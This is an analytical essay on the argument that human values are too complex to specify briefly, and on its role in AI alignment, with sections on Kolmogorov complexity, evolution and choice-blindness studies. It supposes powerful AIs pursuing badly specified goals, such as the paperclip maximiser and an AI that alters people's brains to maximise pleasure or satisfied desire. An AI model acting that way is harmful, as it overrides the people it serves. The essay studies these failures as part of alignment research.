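# The argument that human values are complex: its role in AI alignment and the charge that it stops discussion

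## The argument and the ideas behind it

Complexity of value is the thesis that human values can't be specified briefly without losing most of what matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, earlier the Singularity Institute), developed it in blog posts from 2007 onwards. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want, have since used it to argue that no simple goal, such as making people happy, would be safe to build into a powerful AI. Critics grant that human motives and moral intuitions (immediate judgements of good and bad, made without reasoning from a principle) are messy, but deny that this shows the things people value for their own sake to be complex. They also object when people use "values are complex" to dismiss a simple moral theory or an alignment proposal without examining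 it.

Yudkowsky's article *Complexity of value*, last revised in April 2016, illustrates the idea behind the thesis with an imagined conversation in which a person tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe filled with tiny Q-learning programs (software that learns which actions bring a numerical reward), all receiving high rewards. After further explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it proposes a human in a holodeck, the fully simulated environment of *Star Trek*. The person answers that beliefs ought to be true and that friends ought to be real people, not hallucinations. The AI then asks what makes a human relationship a good one to be happy about, and there is no sign that its questions will end.

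Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not contain. Yudkowsky concludes that writing out "worthwhile happiness" by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule for which pictures contain cats, which he takes to be impossible. He also calls the dialogue a "very bad example" that may still convey an important intuition. That seems about right, because the dialogue is better as an illustration of the thesis than as evidence for it. It assumes that the AI could not have worked out the later answers from the earlier ones, which a sceptic would question. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, has no obvious complaint about the wired brain and might end the conversation there. The comparison with cats is also less discouraging than it sounds, because programs can learn to recognise cats in pictures from examples, without a hand-written rule.

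### Ends, means and scores

The argument concerns only terminal values, the things people value for their own sake. An instrumental value is something a person values because it leads to something else they value. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives the example of someone who wants to give their sister penicillin for her pneumonia. They want her to have the injection only because of what it will do. If they believed penicillin would kill her, they would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. Their wish for her to live does not depend on a further result in this way.

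English has one word, "want", for both attitudes, so Yudkowsky restates the example in the terms of decision theory. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, so that one can describe an agent as seeking the highest score. Here "sister lives" scores 1 and "sister dies" scores 0. The agent also needs a probability for each outcome given each action. In the example she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The agent multiplies each outcome's score by its probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the larger sum:

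- Give penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Withhold penicillin: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

Penicillin does not appear in the scores. Its value comes entirely from the probabilities, and disappears once the agent's beliefs about medicine change. On this account, instrumental value is a planning shortcut that a sensible agent drops when it fails. For example, someone who needs to get into a car to drive to the shop will not tear off the door to do so, because getting in matters only for making the trip.

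A utility function can have any number of terms, so using one doesn't imply that humans have few ends. A long list of things people want doesn't show that they have many ends either, because much of the list may consist of means. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* admits that the two are hard to tell apart. Someone who favours banning guns may think of "less crime" as an end and notice only on reflection that they want it for the sake of human lives and happiness. The "freedom" an opponent of the ban appeals to might be an end or a means. Yudkowsky writes that people do not know what their own values are and can find out only by error-prone "cognitive archaeology". If so, nobody should be very confident about how many terminal values people have, whether they think there are many or only one.

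Such digging needs a standard of success, and the usual candidate is reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches after adjusting their judgements and principles until they fit each other. Suppose someone holds that only happiness matters but also feels sure that the wired brain would be a waste of a life. They must weaken the principle or decide that the feeling was a mistake, and continue until no conflicts remain. The 2016 article concedes that one cannot definitely establish the complexity of value without first settling on a sufficiently precise metaethics (an account of what moral claims are about), such as reflective equilibrium. This concession is significant because what a person feels before any adjustment may be complicated while what they would endorse afterwards is simple, or the other way round, and the thesis requires what they would endorse afterwards to be complex.

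The last idea, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Its standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary, highly capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. On this view, that goal is not an error that more thinking would correct. The underlying dispute is much older than computers. According to a summary of *The Singularity*, an essay by the philosopher of mind David Chalmers on machines more intelligent than people, most of his discussion follows Hume in assuming that values are independent of intelligence. If Kant was right instead, people would have less power to determine a superintelligent machine's values, but a more rational machine would have better ones.

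### How the thesis developed

MIRI lists a book-length paper by Yudkowsky from 2001 on "Friendly AI", his early name for AI that turns out well for humanity. Another followed in 2004 on "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew and understood more. So he was looking for an indirect way to give an AI its goal several years before he argued at length that a direct way would fail. The posts making that argument were partly a reaction to his readers. In *Fake Utility Functions*, from December 2007, he complains of meeting person after person with an "amazingly simple utility function" that they thought would make a superintelligence safe. He thinks his own term for an AI's goal, "supergoal", may have encouraged them to look for one aim that would override all others.

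The best known of these posts is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, has a mother trapped in a burning building. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so he uses a photograph to mark her body and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He can keep adding exceptions, but each one records a single judgement he would have made anyway, and he cannot list them all in advance. He wanted her alive, unhurt and not terrified, and he had views on what could acceptably be sacrificed to achieve this. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than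 an entire human morality."

That conclusion is stronger than the story supports. The pump searches every physically possible future and has no default behaviour, so it can bring about anything the owner has not ruled out. A rescuer who is merely strong and obedient would not have blown up the building. The story shows what happens when a very thorough search is given a badly chosen target, and how much of this applies to a real AI depends on how closely that AI resembles the pump.

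*Fake Utility Functions* adds the psychological claim that people do not derive a parent's love for a child from any other value. Yudkowsky writes that there are a great many such "shards of desire", which he traces to evolution. He also offers a test for anyone who says that one principle lies behind all the rest. If someone proposes "complexity" as the principle, and defends it by pointing out that an AI that wanted complexity would encourage mothers to love their daughters, they have justified complexity by its good effect on love, which suggests that love is what they care about. Someone who really held the principle would have to say that a mother's love is good only because it adds complexity. The test is fair and exposes many bad arguments, but it does not refute a monist (someone who thinks that only one thing is valuable for its own sake) who is willing to say that.

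In December 2008, *What I Think, If Not Why* claimed that English sentences like "make people happy" cannot describe the values of a Friendly AI. *Value is Fragile* added in January 2009 that losing even one component of human values could mean losing nearly everything. By January 2010, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* had appeared on LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion took place. It accepted that values are complex and that people underestimate this, but warned that forum members had begun to assume that an AI with the full complexity of human values must create an equally complex future. The post argued that complex values might lead to a simple future.

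MIRI lists Yudkowsky's first conference paper on the subject as "Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures"; the six-page version in the proceedings has the milder title *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). In the abstract, he calls the problem "solvable, but not simply or trivially so" and recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them, as a basis for further reflection. The 2016 article split the thesis into parts and stated what would make it true. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the Outcome Pump story because people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. In the note, he denies having argued this and says the complexity of values matters for what it takes to get an AI to *want* the right things. The story is consistent with this,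 since the pump understands nothing. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made their wider case about the danger of AI to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The argument in five steps

These writings differ in emphasis and none of them sets the reasoning out as a list. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. A capable AI can have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
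2. What humans value for its own sake has no short description (complexity of value).
3. A goal that omits part of what humans value gives a nearly worthless result when an AI strongly optimises for it (fragility of value).
4. So no short goal that people write by hand will give a good future.
5. So alignment needs an indirect method, and it is hard.

The first premise is only that intelligence will not supply good goals by itself. As the 2016 article notes, this leaves open whether supplying them is difficult. If the right goal were barely longer than "make diamonds", programmers could type it in, and the possibility of paperclip maximisers would not be a great worry.

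For the second premise, the article relies mainly on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list is long, includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, and adventure, and ends in "etc." The items do not seem reducible to one another, and several would be hard to define in code even on their own. "Short" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The article adds that most long strings of data have no short description, so one should expect attempts to compress human values to fail, though it acknowledges that there is "no central demonstration" that they all must.

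The argument requires both premises 2 and 3. If values were complex but not fragile, a short goal might capture most of what people care about, and the resulting future would be very good. If they were fragile but simple, programmers could write them down in full. The article illustrates fragility with a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. An AI that has only 950 of those bytes may produce none of the value rather than 95% of it, for example because the missing bytes said that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy it all. The numbers are invented, and the example shows that some omissions would eliminate all the value, but not that most would.

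People often treat these steps as one. An older LessWrong Wiki entry, *Complexity of value*, argues that because human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, a random AI is highly unlikely to maximise them. This is true if "random" means drawn from all possible goals, with short ones favoured. But no developer picks a goal that way, and the low probability of hitting a complicated target by chance is weak evidence about the probability of hitting it on purpose.

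The conclusion in step 4 is also narrower than its usual paraphrases. The 2016 article says that there is no "simple and non-meta" solution. A non-meta, or object-level, goal specifies what the AI should bring about, such as maximum happiness. A meta goal specifies how the AI should find out what to bring about. Yudkowsky's examples include coherent extrapolated volition, detecting ambiguities in instructions and asking about them, and modelling what the user means and doing that. The thesis does not rule out any of these, even if the initial instruction is short.

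The article's truth condition narrows the claim further: complexity of value is true if there is no "reliably knowable" way to specify an AI's object-level preferences briefly and still get enough of the possible value, using workable and acceptable methods of AI development. The qualifications exclude some awkward cases. For example, a tiny program might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories, making and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. This program would be a short description in the strict sense, but it does not count under the article's condition because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and mistreat a vast number of simulated minds.

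With these qualifications, the claim is about what engineers could responsibly do, and it no longer settles much in moral philosophy. A hedonist could accept it, since she might hold that pleasure is the only terminal value and also that nobody can write a short piece of code that tells real pleasure from a counter going up inside a program. For her, the complexity would lie in describing that one value to a machine. Anyone who cites the thesis against her moral theory needs a stronger second premise, about human ends themselves, and the truth condition does not supply one.

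### Why the fifth step needs more

Step 4, the claim that no short hand-written goal will do, is about one way of building an AI. Step 5 goes further, because its claims that alignment is hard and needs an indirect method are about all the other ways.

The first of these is easier to defend. If a short hand-written goal fails, one could try a long one, but the 2016 article's comparison with cat recognition gives a decent reason to think nobody could write it. The remaining options are to build AI systems that have no sweeping goal and only carry out limited tasks, or to have the AI get its goal from people in some other way. The best-known example of the latter is value learning, in which the AI infers from data what people value.

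The step from "indirect" to "hard" requires a reason to expect the indirect methods to go wrong. Complexity alone does not provide one, because people routinely get complicated things into computers by having the computers learn them. Yudkowsky recognises this and gives further reasons. The examples an AI learns from may fail to settle some detail of human values, and if values are fragile, that detail could matter enormously. He also thinks that morality, unlike factual reasoning, has no simple core. Humans evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the general methods of reasoning they acquired in doing so later allowed them to discover relativity. He does not expect ethics to generalise in this way, so an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may still fail on a fourth. These are serious reasons, but they are further claims about learning and generalisation, and accepting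 the argument's first four steps does not commit anyone to them. Evidence about how trained systems behave can count for or against them.

Alignment could be difficult even if human values were simple. On Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a copy of the 2016 article with readers' comments, one commenter argues that what matters is whether people are ready to commit irrevocably to a concrete statement of what they want. They plainly are not, and would not be even if everyone were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible. The commenter doubts that the complexity of values makes much practical difference beyond that point. If this is right, an alignment researcher can worry as much as Yudkowsky does while undecided about premise 2.

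A reply on the same page sets out two possibilities for how much complexity matters. People may be unsure only about humanity's distant future, and there may be simple and robust ways to tell a good result from a catastrophe when an AI does an ordinary job. In that case, one could build an AI that does ordinary jobs and avoid most of the trouble. Alternatively, the trouble may return even with an order to paint all the cars pink, because the AI must somehow be told not to cover the galaxies with pink cars. Complexity would then matter for nearly everything one might ask of a powerful machine. Nobody in the exchange shows which possibility is correct. The answer depends on how much of human morality a limited task draws on, which is a different question from how much of it there is.

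## How the complexity of a value is measured

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program in some fixed programming language that outputs x. For example, a program can produce a 32-character string made of "ab" written sixteen times with a single instruction to repeat. If someone hits 32 keys at random, the shortest program that outputs the resulting string probably just contains the string and a command to print it. The first string therefore has a much lower Kolmogorov complexity, even though both are the same length.

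The measure ignores how long the program takes to run and how hard it is to find. No general method can compute it. Upper bounds are easy to get, because a compressed file together with the program that unpacks it is one description of the original. Lower bounds are harder, because every consistent set of mathematical axioms has a threshold above which it cannot prove that any particular string is that complex. So even if human values are extremely complex, one shouldn't expect a proof of it. The argument that they are complex has to rest on failed attempts to find a short description and on reasons to expect further attempts to fail.

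To measure a value's complexity, one must first represent the value as a string of characters. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky uses all the judgements a person would make, and holds that a finite message could describe them, though not a small one. The number of judgements is not what makes the message long. He compares adding exceptions to a wish with programming a calculator by typing in facts, such as that fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one. There are infinitely many of these facts, but a short program for addition generates them all. An endless series of corrections is therefore a good reason not to specify a value one judgement at a time, but it leaves open whether a short rule could generate the judgements.

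### What the language already contains

The length of the shortest program depends on the language, though only up to a point. Suppose x has a program of 500 bits in language 2. To produce x in language 1, one can write an interpreter for language 2 and attach the 500-bit program to it. If the interpreter takes c bits, then:

K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c

The same c works for every x, because the interpreter does not depend on the program it runs. The argument also holds with the two languages swapped, so the complexities of x in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant.

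Mathematicians can often ignore the constant because they study what happens as strings grow without limit. Human values are a single object of fixed size, so the constant never becomes negligible. If language 2 has a built-in command that recognises persons, "keep every person alive" is a very short program. If language 1 has only arithmetic and memory operations, its interpreter for language 2 must include a definition of "person", which could be longer than everything else in the specification.

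Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake runs to about 600 characters in English, yet the Arbital article claims that nobody could encode it in a page of Python. Both can be true, because an English reader already knows what "friendship" and "adventure" mean, while a Python program would have to define them. In the Outcome Pump post, Yudkowsky considers an extreme case, the wish "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." That sentence is enough if the genie already shares all of the wisher's criteria, but he points out that someone with such a genie wouldn't need to make a wish at all.

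Saying that human values are complex is incomplete without specifying the language used to describe them. For a programmer starting from scratch, that language is something like Python. For an AI that has already formed concepts by observing the world, it might be a language that includes those concepts. The same values could be complex in the first language and simple in the second. Someone would still have to find the short description and get the AI to act on it.

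### Counting the short descriptions

Yudkowsky's general reason for expecting short descriptions to fail is that there are not enough of them. Suppose the exact specification of some value is 1,000 bytes long, which is 8,000 bits. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of this length. A description of at most 990 bytes has at most 7,920 bits. There is one description of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on:

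1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁷⁹²⁰ = 2⁷⁹²¹ − 1

There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes and fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ descriptions of 990 bytes or less. Each description produces at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 2⁷⁹ of these strings (about 1 in 6 × 10²³) have a description that short.

The Arbital article gives the figure as fewer than 1 in 1,024, which is true but far looser than necessary. That bound applies to strings that can be compressed by more than 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so the article may have confused bits with bytes. The correct figure supports the argument more strongly. For a description of 10 bytes, which is closer to what people mean by a simple principle, the fraction is below 1 in 2⁷⁹¹⁹.

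This result holds in every language, since it depends only on how many descriptions there are. The choice of language determines which few strings have short descriptions. Anyone can design a language that gives a chosen 1,000-byte string a one-letter name, though this makes the descriptions of other strings slightly longer.

### Whether human values resemble a random string

The counting argument applies to strings drawn at random, with every string equally likely. Many interesting strings did not arise that way. For example, a program much shorter than 990 bytes can compute the first 1,000 bytes of the binary digits of pi. Those bytes look random, so someone who knew nothing else about them might use the counting argument to conclude that even a 990-byte description was extremely unlikely to exist.

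The counting argument can't settle whether human values are complex, because the two sides disagree about whether those values resemble a random draw. If the 1,000 bytes record facts that are independent of one another, they are already incompressible and counting adds nothing. If we don't know whether the facts are independent, we can't justify treating them as a random draw. The argument supports only the weaker claim that a short principle needs positive evidence, because most candidates will be wrong.

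Human values may also be compressible to some extent. An older LessWrong Wiki entry on the thesis concedes that simple rules can represent many human choices, and mentions the desire to survive. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope notes that real data tend to occupy a small part of the space of possible data, and he expects AI systems to occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds. A uniform draw from all possible values seems a poor model of human values too, though Pope's point is about AI designs.

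However, something compressible can still be long after it is compressed. A long novel compresses to a fraction of its size but still takes up more than 100,000 bytes. Rejecting the counting argument therefore removes one reason to think that values are complex, but does not show that they are simple.

How complex we should expect value to be depends partly on metaethics. In the comments on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, the philosopher Toby Ord observed that many LessWrong posts combined complex value with anti-realism, the denial that there are objective moral facts. These views fit together well, because if value depends on what humans happen to be like, it can inherit their complexity, and a general preference for simple theories is no objection. Ord thought that moral realism and simple value also fit together, and that the forum was wrong to give this pair almost no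 chance. In the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 56.3% accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. Another commenter replied that the gap was much smaller among specialists in metaethics, at 42.5% to 38.2%.

These percentages are a reason not to treat a long description as the obvious default, although they don't measure complexity and a realist can believe that the moral facts are complicated.

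### Rough bounds

The human genome sets a rough upper limit on the complexity of the innate part of human values. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because it is one of four letters. The total is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The genome also has to hold the instructions for building the whole body, so the innate part of human values is probably far smaller than this limit.

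The limit covers only what is innate. A person's idea of a good marriage or a fair trial also depends on what they have seen, read and been told, and the genome contains none of this. The genome is also an incomplete description by itself because it needs a living cell to read it. The cell plays roughly the role of the programming language, so the constant from earlier applies here too. The limit of 775 megabytes is 775,000 times as large as the 1,000-byte specification in Yudkowsky's example, so people can accept it and still disagree widely about how complex values are.

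On one reading of Yudkowsky's early posts, he expected human values to be more complex than a 100-line program but simpler than a full simulation of a person. The lower limit is based on his long series of posts about what makes life worth living in a very good future, which would have been unnecessary if values were that simple. The upper limit is based on his tracing values to the genome. He may well have expected this, but neither limit is secure. Short rules can have consequences that take many books to describe, as the rules of chess do, so the length of his posts is weak evidence. The upper limit assumes that experience adds little to what people are born with.

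People's ability to understand things might set a different sort of limit. Q Home, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, proposes in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025) that people by default care only about things they could in principle easily comprehend or influence. On this view, people care about a diamond as a lump they can see and pick up. They are less likely to care about its individual atoms, and least likely to care about quantum entanglements between those atoms and other objects.

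Part of the reasoning is that people could not have come to value something they had no way to grasp or affect, and that new values grow out of similar older ones, as a subtle notion of fairness grows out of a cruder one. Q Home adds that values without much shared structure would feel like an endless list of obscure rules that no one could remember or follow.

The commenter TsviBT objected that people value some things they do not fully understand. For example, part of the point of having a friend is that a friend is another mind that can always surprise you. Q Home replied that people in such cases care about a comprehensible property of an incomprehensible thing. For example, someone can want a random number generator to keep its current algorithm, whatever that is, without being able to understand the numbers it produces.

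That seems a fair answer to TsviBT, but another commenter pointed out that people desired delicious food long before they understood its chemistry. Q Home accepts that some judgements, such as that a song is beautiful, depend on "inscrutable brain machinery", and argues that an AI would need to know little about the machinery to leave people's values undamaged. This may be enough for Q Home's purposes, but it doesn't put much of a limit on Kolmogorov complexity. A song is easy to pay attention to, but a program that sorts beautiful songs from dull ones might be very long. People can also comprehend a great many things one at a time.

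### Specifications that refer to people

The thesis rules out only simple goals that are also "non-meta", because it concerns an AI that receives no further information from humans once it is built. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x | y), accounts for such information. It is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. Let x be a specification of human values and y a large body of observations of humans. The thesis is that K(x) is large. Someone who tells an AI to find out what people value and pursue it is assuming that K(x | y) is small. Both claims can be true, because the observations supply information that the program would otherwise have to contain.

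Nobody knows how small K(x | y) is. According to a companion page that the Arbital article summarises, no known simple rule takes observations of humans and returns their true values, or even a good target for an AI that only carries out limited tasks. A short rule may still exist, and K(x | y) would then be small even if nobody could find the rule.

In the comments on the article, a reader guessed that a "meta" solution meant giving the AI a model of a human, copied at the level of neurons or molecules, which it could run and keep questioning. Yudkowsky meant something broader, but the reader's example shows that a long description isn't necessarily hard to write. The model would be an enormous file, but with good enough scanning technology, people might produce it without understanding anything in it.

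The program that would rerun evolution, searching a hundred billion species for one like humanity, is a short description that nobody could use. Yudkowsky imagines it as a Turing machine (a minimal mathematical model of a computer) with perhaps 100 states. With two symbols, a machine of that size takes about 220 bytes to write down, less than a quarter of the length of his 1,000-byte specification. A program that small is conceivable because singling out one item from a list of a hundred billion takes only 37 bits (2³⁷ is about 137 billion). Almost all the difficulty is in the running time, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

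If a machine like this exists, the usual slogan that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity is false, but AI developers are no better off. The article's truth condition avoids this problem by counting only workable and acceptable methods. This makes the thesis more relevant to engineering but less mathematically exact, because what is workable depends on the available computers and techniques.

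### Complex values and complex outcomes

The complexity of an AI's values is also different from the complexity of the world it would create. Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to LessWrong, argues for this in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* with an imaginary alien. The alien has all the values of a typical human, plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with orgasmium (matter arranged to experience as much pleasure as possible). As long as he has no way to do this, he is hard to tell apart from a human. His values are no less complex than ours, but if he passes them on to a superintelligent AI, the universe will end up rather simple.

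Dai suspects, but is unsure, that people may resemble the alien. Most human desires seem easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, but a few may not be, and those few would largely shape the future. If so, an AI with only the values that scale with resources might achieve almost everything people want, and programmers might be able to write those values down by hand.

The proposal works only if the total value is the sum of the separate values, as Dai acknowledges. Suppose friendship can contribute at most 10 points, while happy lives can contribute a million. If the two are added, an AI that ignores friendship loses 10 points out of 1,000,010. If they are multiplied, an AI that leaves friendship at zero brings the total to zero, so the specification would have to include friendship.

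One commenter replied that either kind of clean formula already assumes that values are simple, because some values concern how other values should fit together. Another listed values that might scale, including safety, power, immortality, exploration, compassion and having descendants. If even half of these belong on the list, the hand-written specification will not be very short.

Simple goals can also have complicated results. A commenter on Dai's post noted that the goal of winning at Go is easy to state but has led people to write elaborate programs. The commenter added that the goal of having as many offspring as possible can lead to immense diversity.

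Others replied that looking complicated is not the same as having high Kolmogorov complexity. The Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape, comes from a very short formula. And if there are finitely many possible outcomes, a program can score them all and print the best one, so:

K(best outcome) ≤ K(set of outcomes) + K(goal) + constant

If several outcomes tie for best, the program can print the first one it finds. A simple goal therefore has at least one simple solution, provided that the set of outcomes is also simple to describe. The commenter objected that a simple problem can have complex solutions. For example, every multiple of pi solves sin(x) = 0, including multiples too large to describe briefly, but the equation also has the simple solution 0. The known proofs of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, are very long, but a short program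 that tried every possible proof in order would eventually find one.

The argument depends on the word "eventually", because searching every outcome, like rerunning evolution, would take more computation than anyone could carry out. A brute-force Go program can be short, but it is far too slow for real play, where a program has to choose a move within a reasonable time. The inequality also includes the set of outcomes, and describing what is possible in a real galaxy requires a great deal of information about its stars and planets. So an AI with a very short goal could leave behind a world that needs a very long description.

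Even the alien's universe might be more complex than Dai suggests. The commenter who brought up Go argued that filling it with orgasmium would involve interstellar travel, nuclear fusion and the conquest of any civilisations in the way. Another participant agreed that this would be complex, but doubted that most people value that kind of complexity for its own sake.

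## Drives, moral intuitions and terminal values

Before asking how long a description of human values would have to be, one has to decide what it is a description of. People use the word "values" for at least five different things. Take a woman who plays slot machines and wants to stop:

| What "values" can mean | The gambler's case | How someone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: what a person does | She plays most Fridays | Watch her |
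| Drive: an evolved or learned tendency to pursue or avoid something, whether or not the person approves of it | She feels a strong pull whenever she passes the arcade | See what she will give up for a game, or record her brain activity |
| Moral intuition: an immediate judgement of good or bad, right or wrong | It seems shameful to leave a debt to another gambler unpaid | Ask for a quick verdict on a case |
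| Endorsed principle: a general rule she accepts when she thinks about it | "Never risk money your family needs" | Ask which rules she would defend, and why |
| Terminal value: what she values for its own sake | Her children's welfare, and perhaps excitement | No direct method exists |

Her behaviour is a poor guide to her drives and values. On Fridays when her sister keeps her bank card, she stays at home, though the pull to go out is as strong as ever. Someone who inferred her values from her choices would have to conclude that her values change whenever her sister is away.

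Yudkowsky criticizes a related mistake in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. An imaginary philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son is really pursuing her own happiness. When someone points out that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she still valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, the programmer's term for confusing two kinds of data. We can infer from the mother's choice that she ranked the action highest, but not which outcome she wanted.

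The gambler's intuitions and principles also conflict. She feels at once that she must pay the other gambler, and feels very little when she takes the money from the family's savings, but her principle puts the family ahead of the debt. To reach reflective equilibrium she would have to revise either her intuitions or her principle, and it isn't obvious in advance which.

Her principle is not a terminal value either. She accepts it because of what happens to families that run out of money. If she inherited a fortune, she could drop the principle and would still care about her children as much as before.

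Excitement is harder to classify. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* gives the enjoyment of chocolate as an example of a terminal value, provided the person otherwise approves of the enjoyment. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by MIRI researchers Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), makes a similar point using Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. In their example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. If the gambler would gladly take a pill that removed her urge to play, the urge is not something she values, though she might still want excitement from a cheaper source.

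### Why there are so many drives

*Fake Utility Functions* traces people's many "shards of desire" to evolution. Yudkowsky sets out the reasoning in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), which starts from a mismatch between natural selection and human desires. Natural selection spreads genes according to how many copies they leave, including copies in relatives, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. An organism's other qualities, even survival, matter only if they affect that number. Yet people happily use condoms, and nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

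A creature that cared only about its fitness is possible in principle. People sometimes object that it would starve without a separate drive to eat. Yudkowsky replies that it would eat because it knew that starving creatures don't reproduce. It would also give up sweets as soon as they harmed its chances of reproducing, and have no interest in sex with contraception.

However, natural selection could not have produced an animal that deliberately pursues fitness. Such an animal would have to know what leads to reproductive success, and biologists have understood the full range of causes only in the last century. Genes could in theory have supplied this knowledge from birth, but that would have meant redesigning the whole brain at once, and selection can only modify what is already there.

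Animals were learning from rewards millions of years before humans existed. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, which lets it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. No animal can work this out, but it doesn't need to if apples taste good. Reward signals were useful if they came soon after the behaviour and correlated with reproduction in the long run. Animals therefore evolved separate rewards for eating, building nests, driving off rivals, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex.

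When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. This was a much smaller change than replacing those rewards with a single concern for fitness. Their descendants became very good at getting these rewards without reproducing, for example through chocolate, birth control and recordings of Bach.

This is a convincing explanation of why people have many drives and why they don't share evolution's "goal". It rules out reproduction as the one thing everybody secretly wants. But it gives no count of the drives, and "a thousand shards of desire" is a figure of speech. The phrase also covers both a taste for fat and love for one's children. The gambler might be pleased to lose the taste for fat and horrified to lose the love for his children, yet on Yudkowsky's account both have the same sort of history.

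Yudkowsky approves of how things turned out. He says a universe full of efficient replicators would be a poor use of the galaxies by human tastes for novelty, complexity and challenge, and cheerfully adds that those tastes also came from evolution. But his approval is a judgement separate from the evolutionary history. The evolutionary argument establishes that humans have many drives. It is still disputed whether this implies many terminal values, and whether a drive's origin counts against that drive.

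### Wanting and liking

A single drive can include both wanting, the pull towards something, and liking, the pleasure of having it. Muehlhauser and Helm cite a review by the neuroscientists Aldridge and Berridge, who describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions, called hedonic hotspots, add to a sensation. One pattern of brain activity encodes the taste of sugar, and further activity makes the taste pleasant. Wanting depends on the brain's dopamine system. If different mechanisms produce the two, a person can want something without liking it, and a gambler may feel drawn to slot machines long after she has stopped enjoying them.

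The difference between pleasure and desire matters if someone proposes to give an AI one of them as its goal. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a very powerful AI that has to maximise human pleasure, defined as this gloss. It might alter people's brains so that lying motionless on the ground gave them the greatest possible pleasure. An AI that had to satisfy as many desires as possible might instead alter people so that lying on the ground was all they wanted. That would be easier than satisfying people's current desires, which are inconsistent within each person and conflict between people.

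Neither future sounds attractive, but the distinction between wanting and liking does not by itself show that people have more terminal values. A hedonist can accept the distinction and say that only liking matters, and that wanting without liking is a malfunction that gamblers would be better off without. Her theory of value would be as simple as before, even if human motivation is more complicated than she had thought.

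### How far the experiments have held up

Muehlhauser and Helm also collect evidence from psychology and neuroscience. They begin with research on motivation, which they take to show that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and are often wrong. In one case, the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain no longer worked. Researchers showed the word "walk" to the right half, and he got up and walked away. When they asked him why, he answered with the left half, which had not seen the word, and said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

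Their main example involves ordinary people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they mentioned in a later interview are included. They were no better at noticing swaps when the two faces looked less alike.

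Participants explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the ones they had. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of a participant who chose a solemn woman and then praised the other woman's smile. Johansson and colleagues discuss the opposite case, in which a participant mentioned a smile while explaining the choice of a solemn face. That must have been a true memory of the smiling woman they had originally picked, so participants evidently still gave some of their real reasons after the faces were swapped.

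Researchers call the effect choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that others have reproduced it in various domains. Its meaning is less certain, because people may notice a swap and keep quiet. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the experiment had ruled out that participants were merely afraid to speak up.

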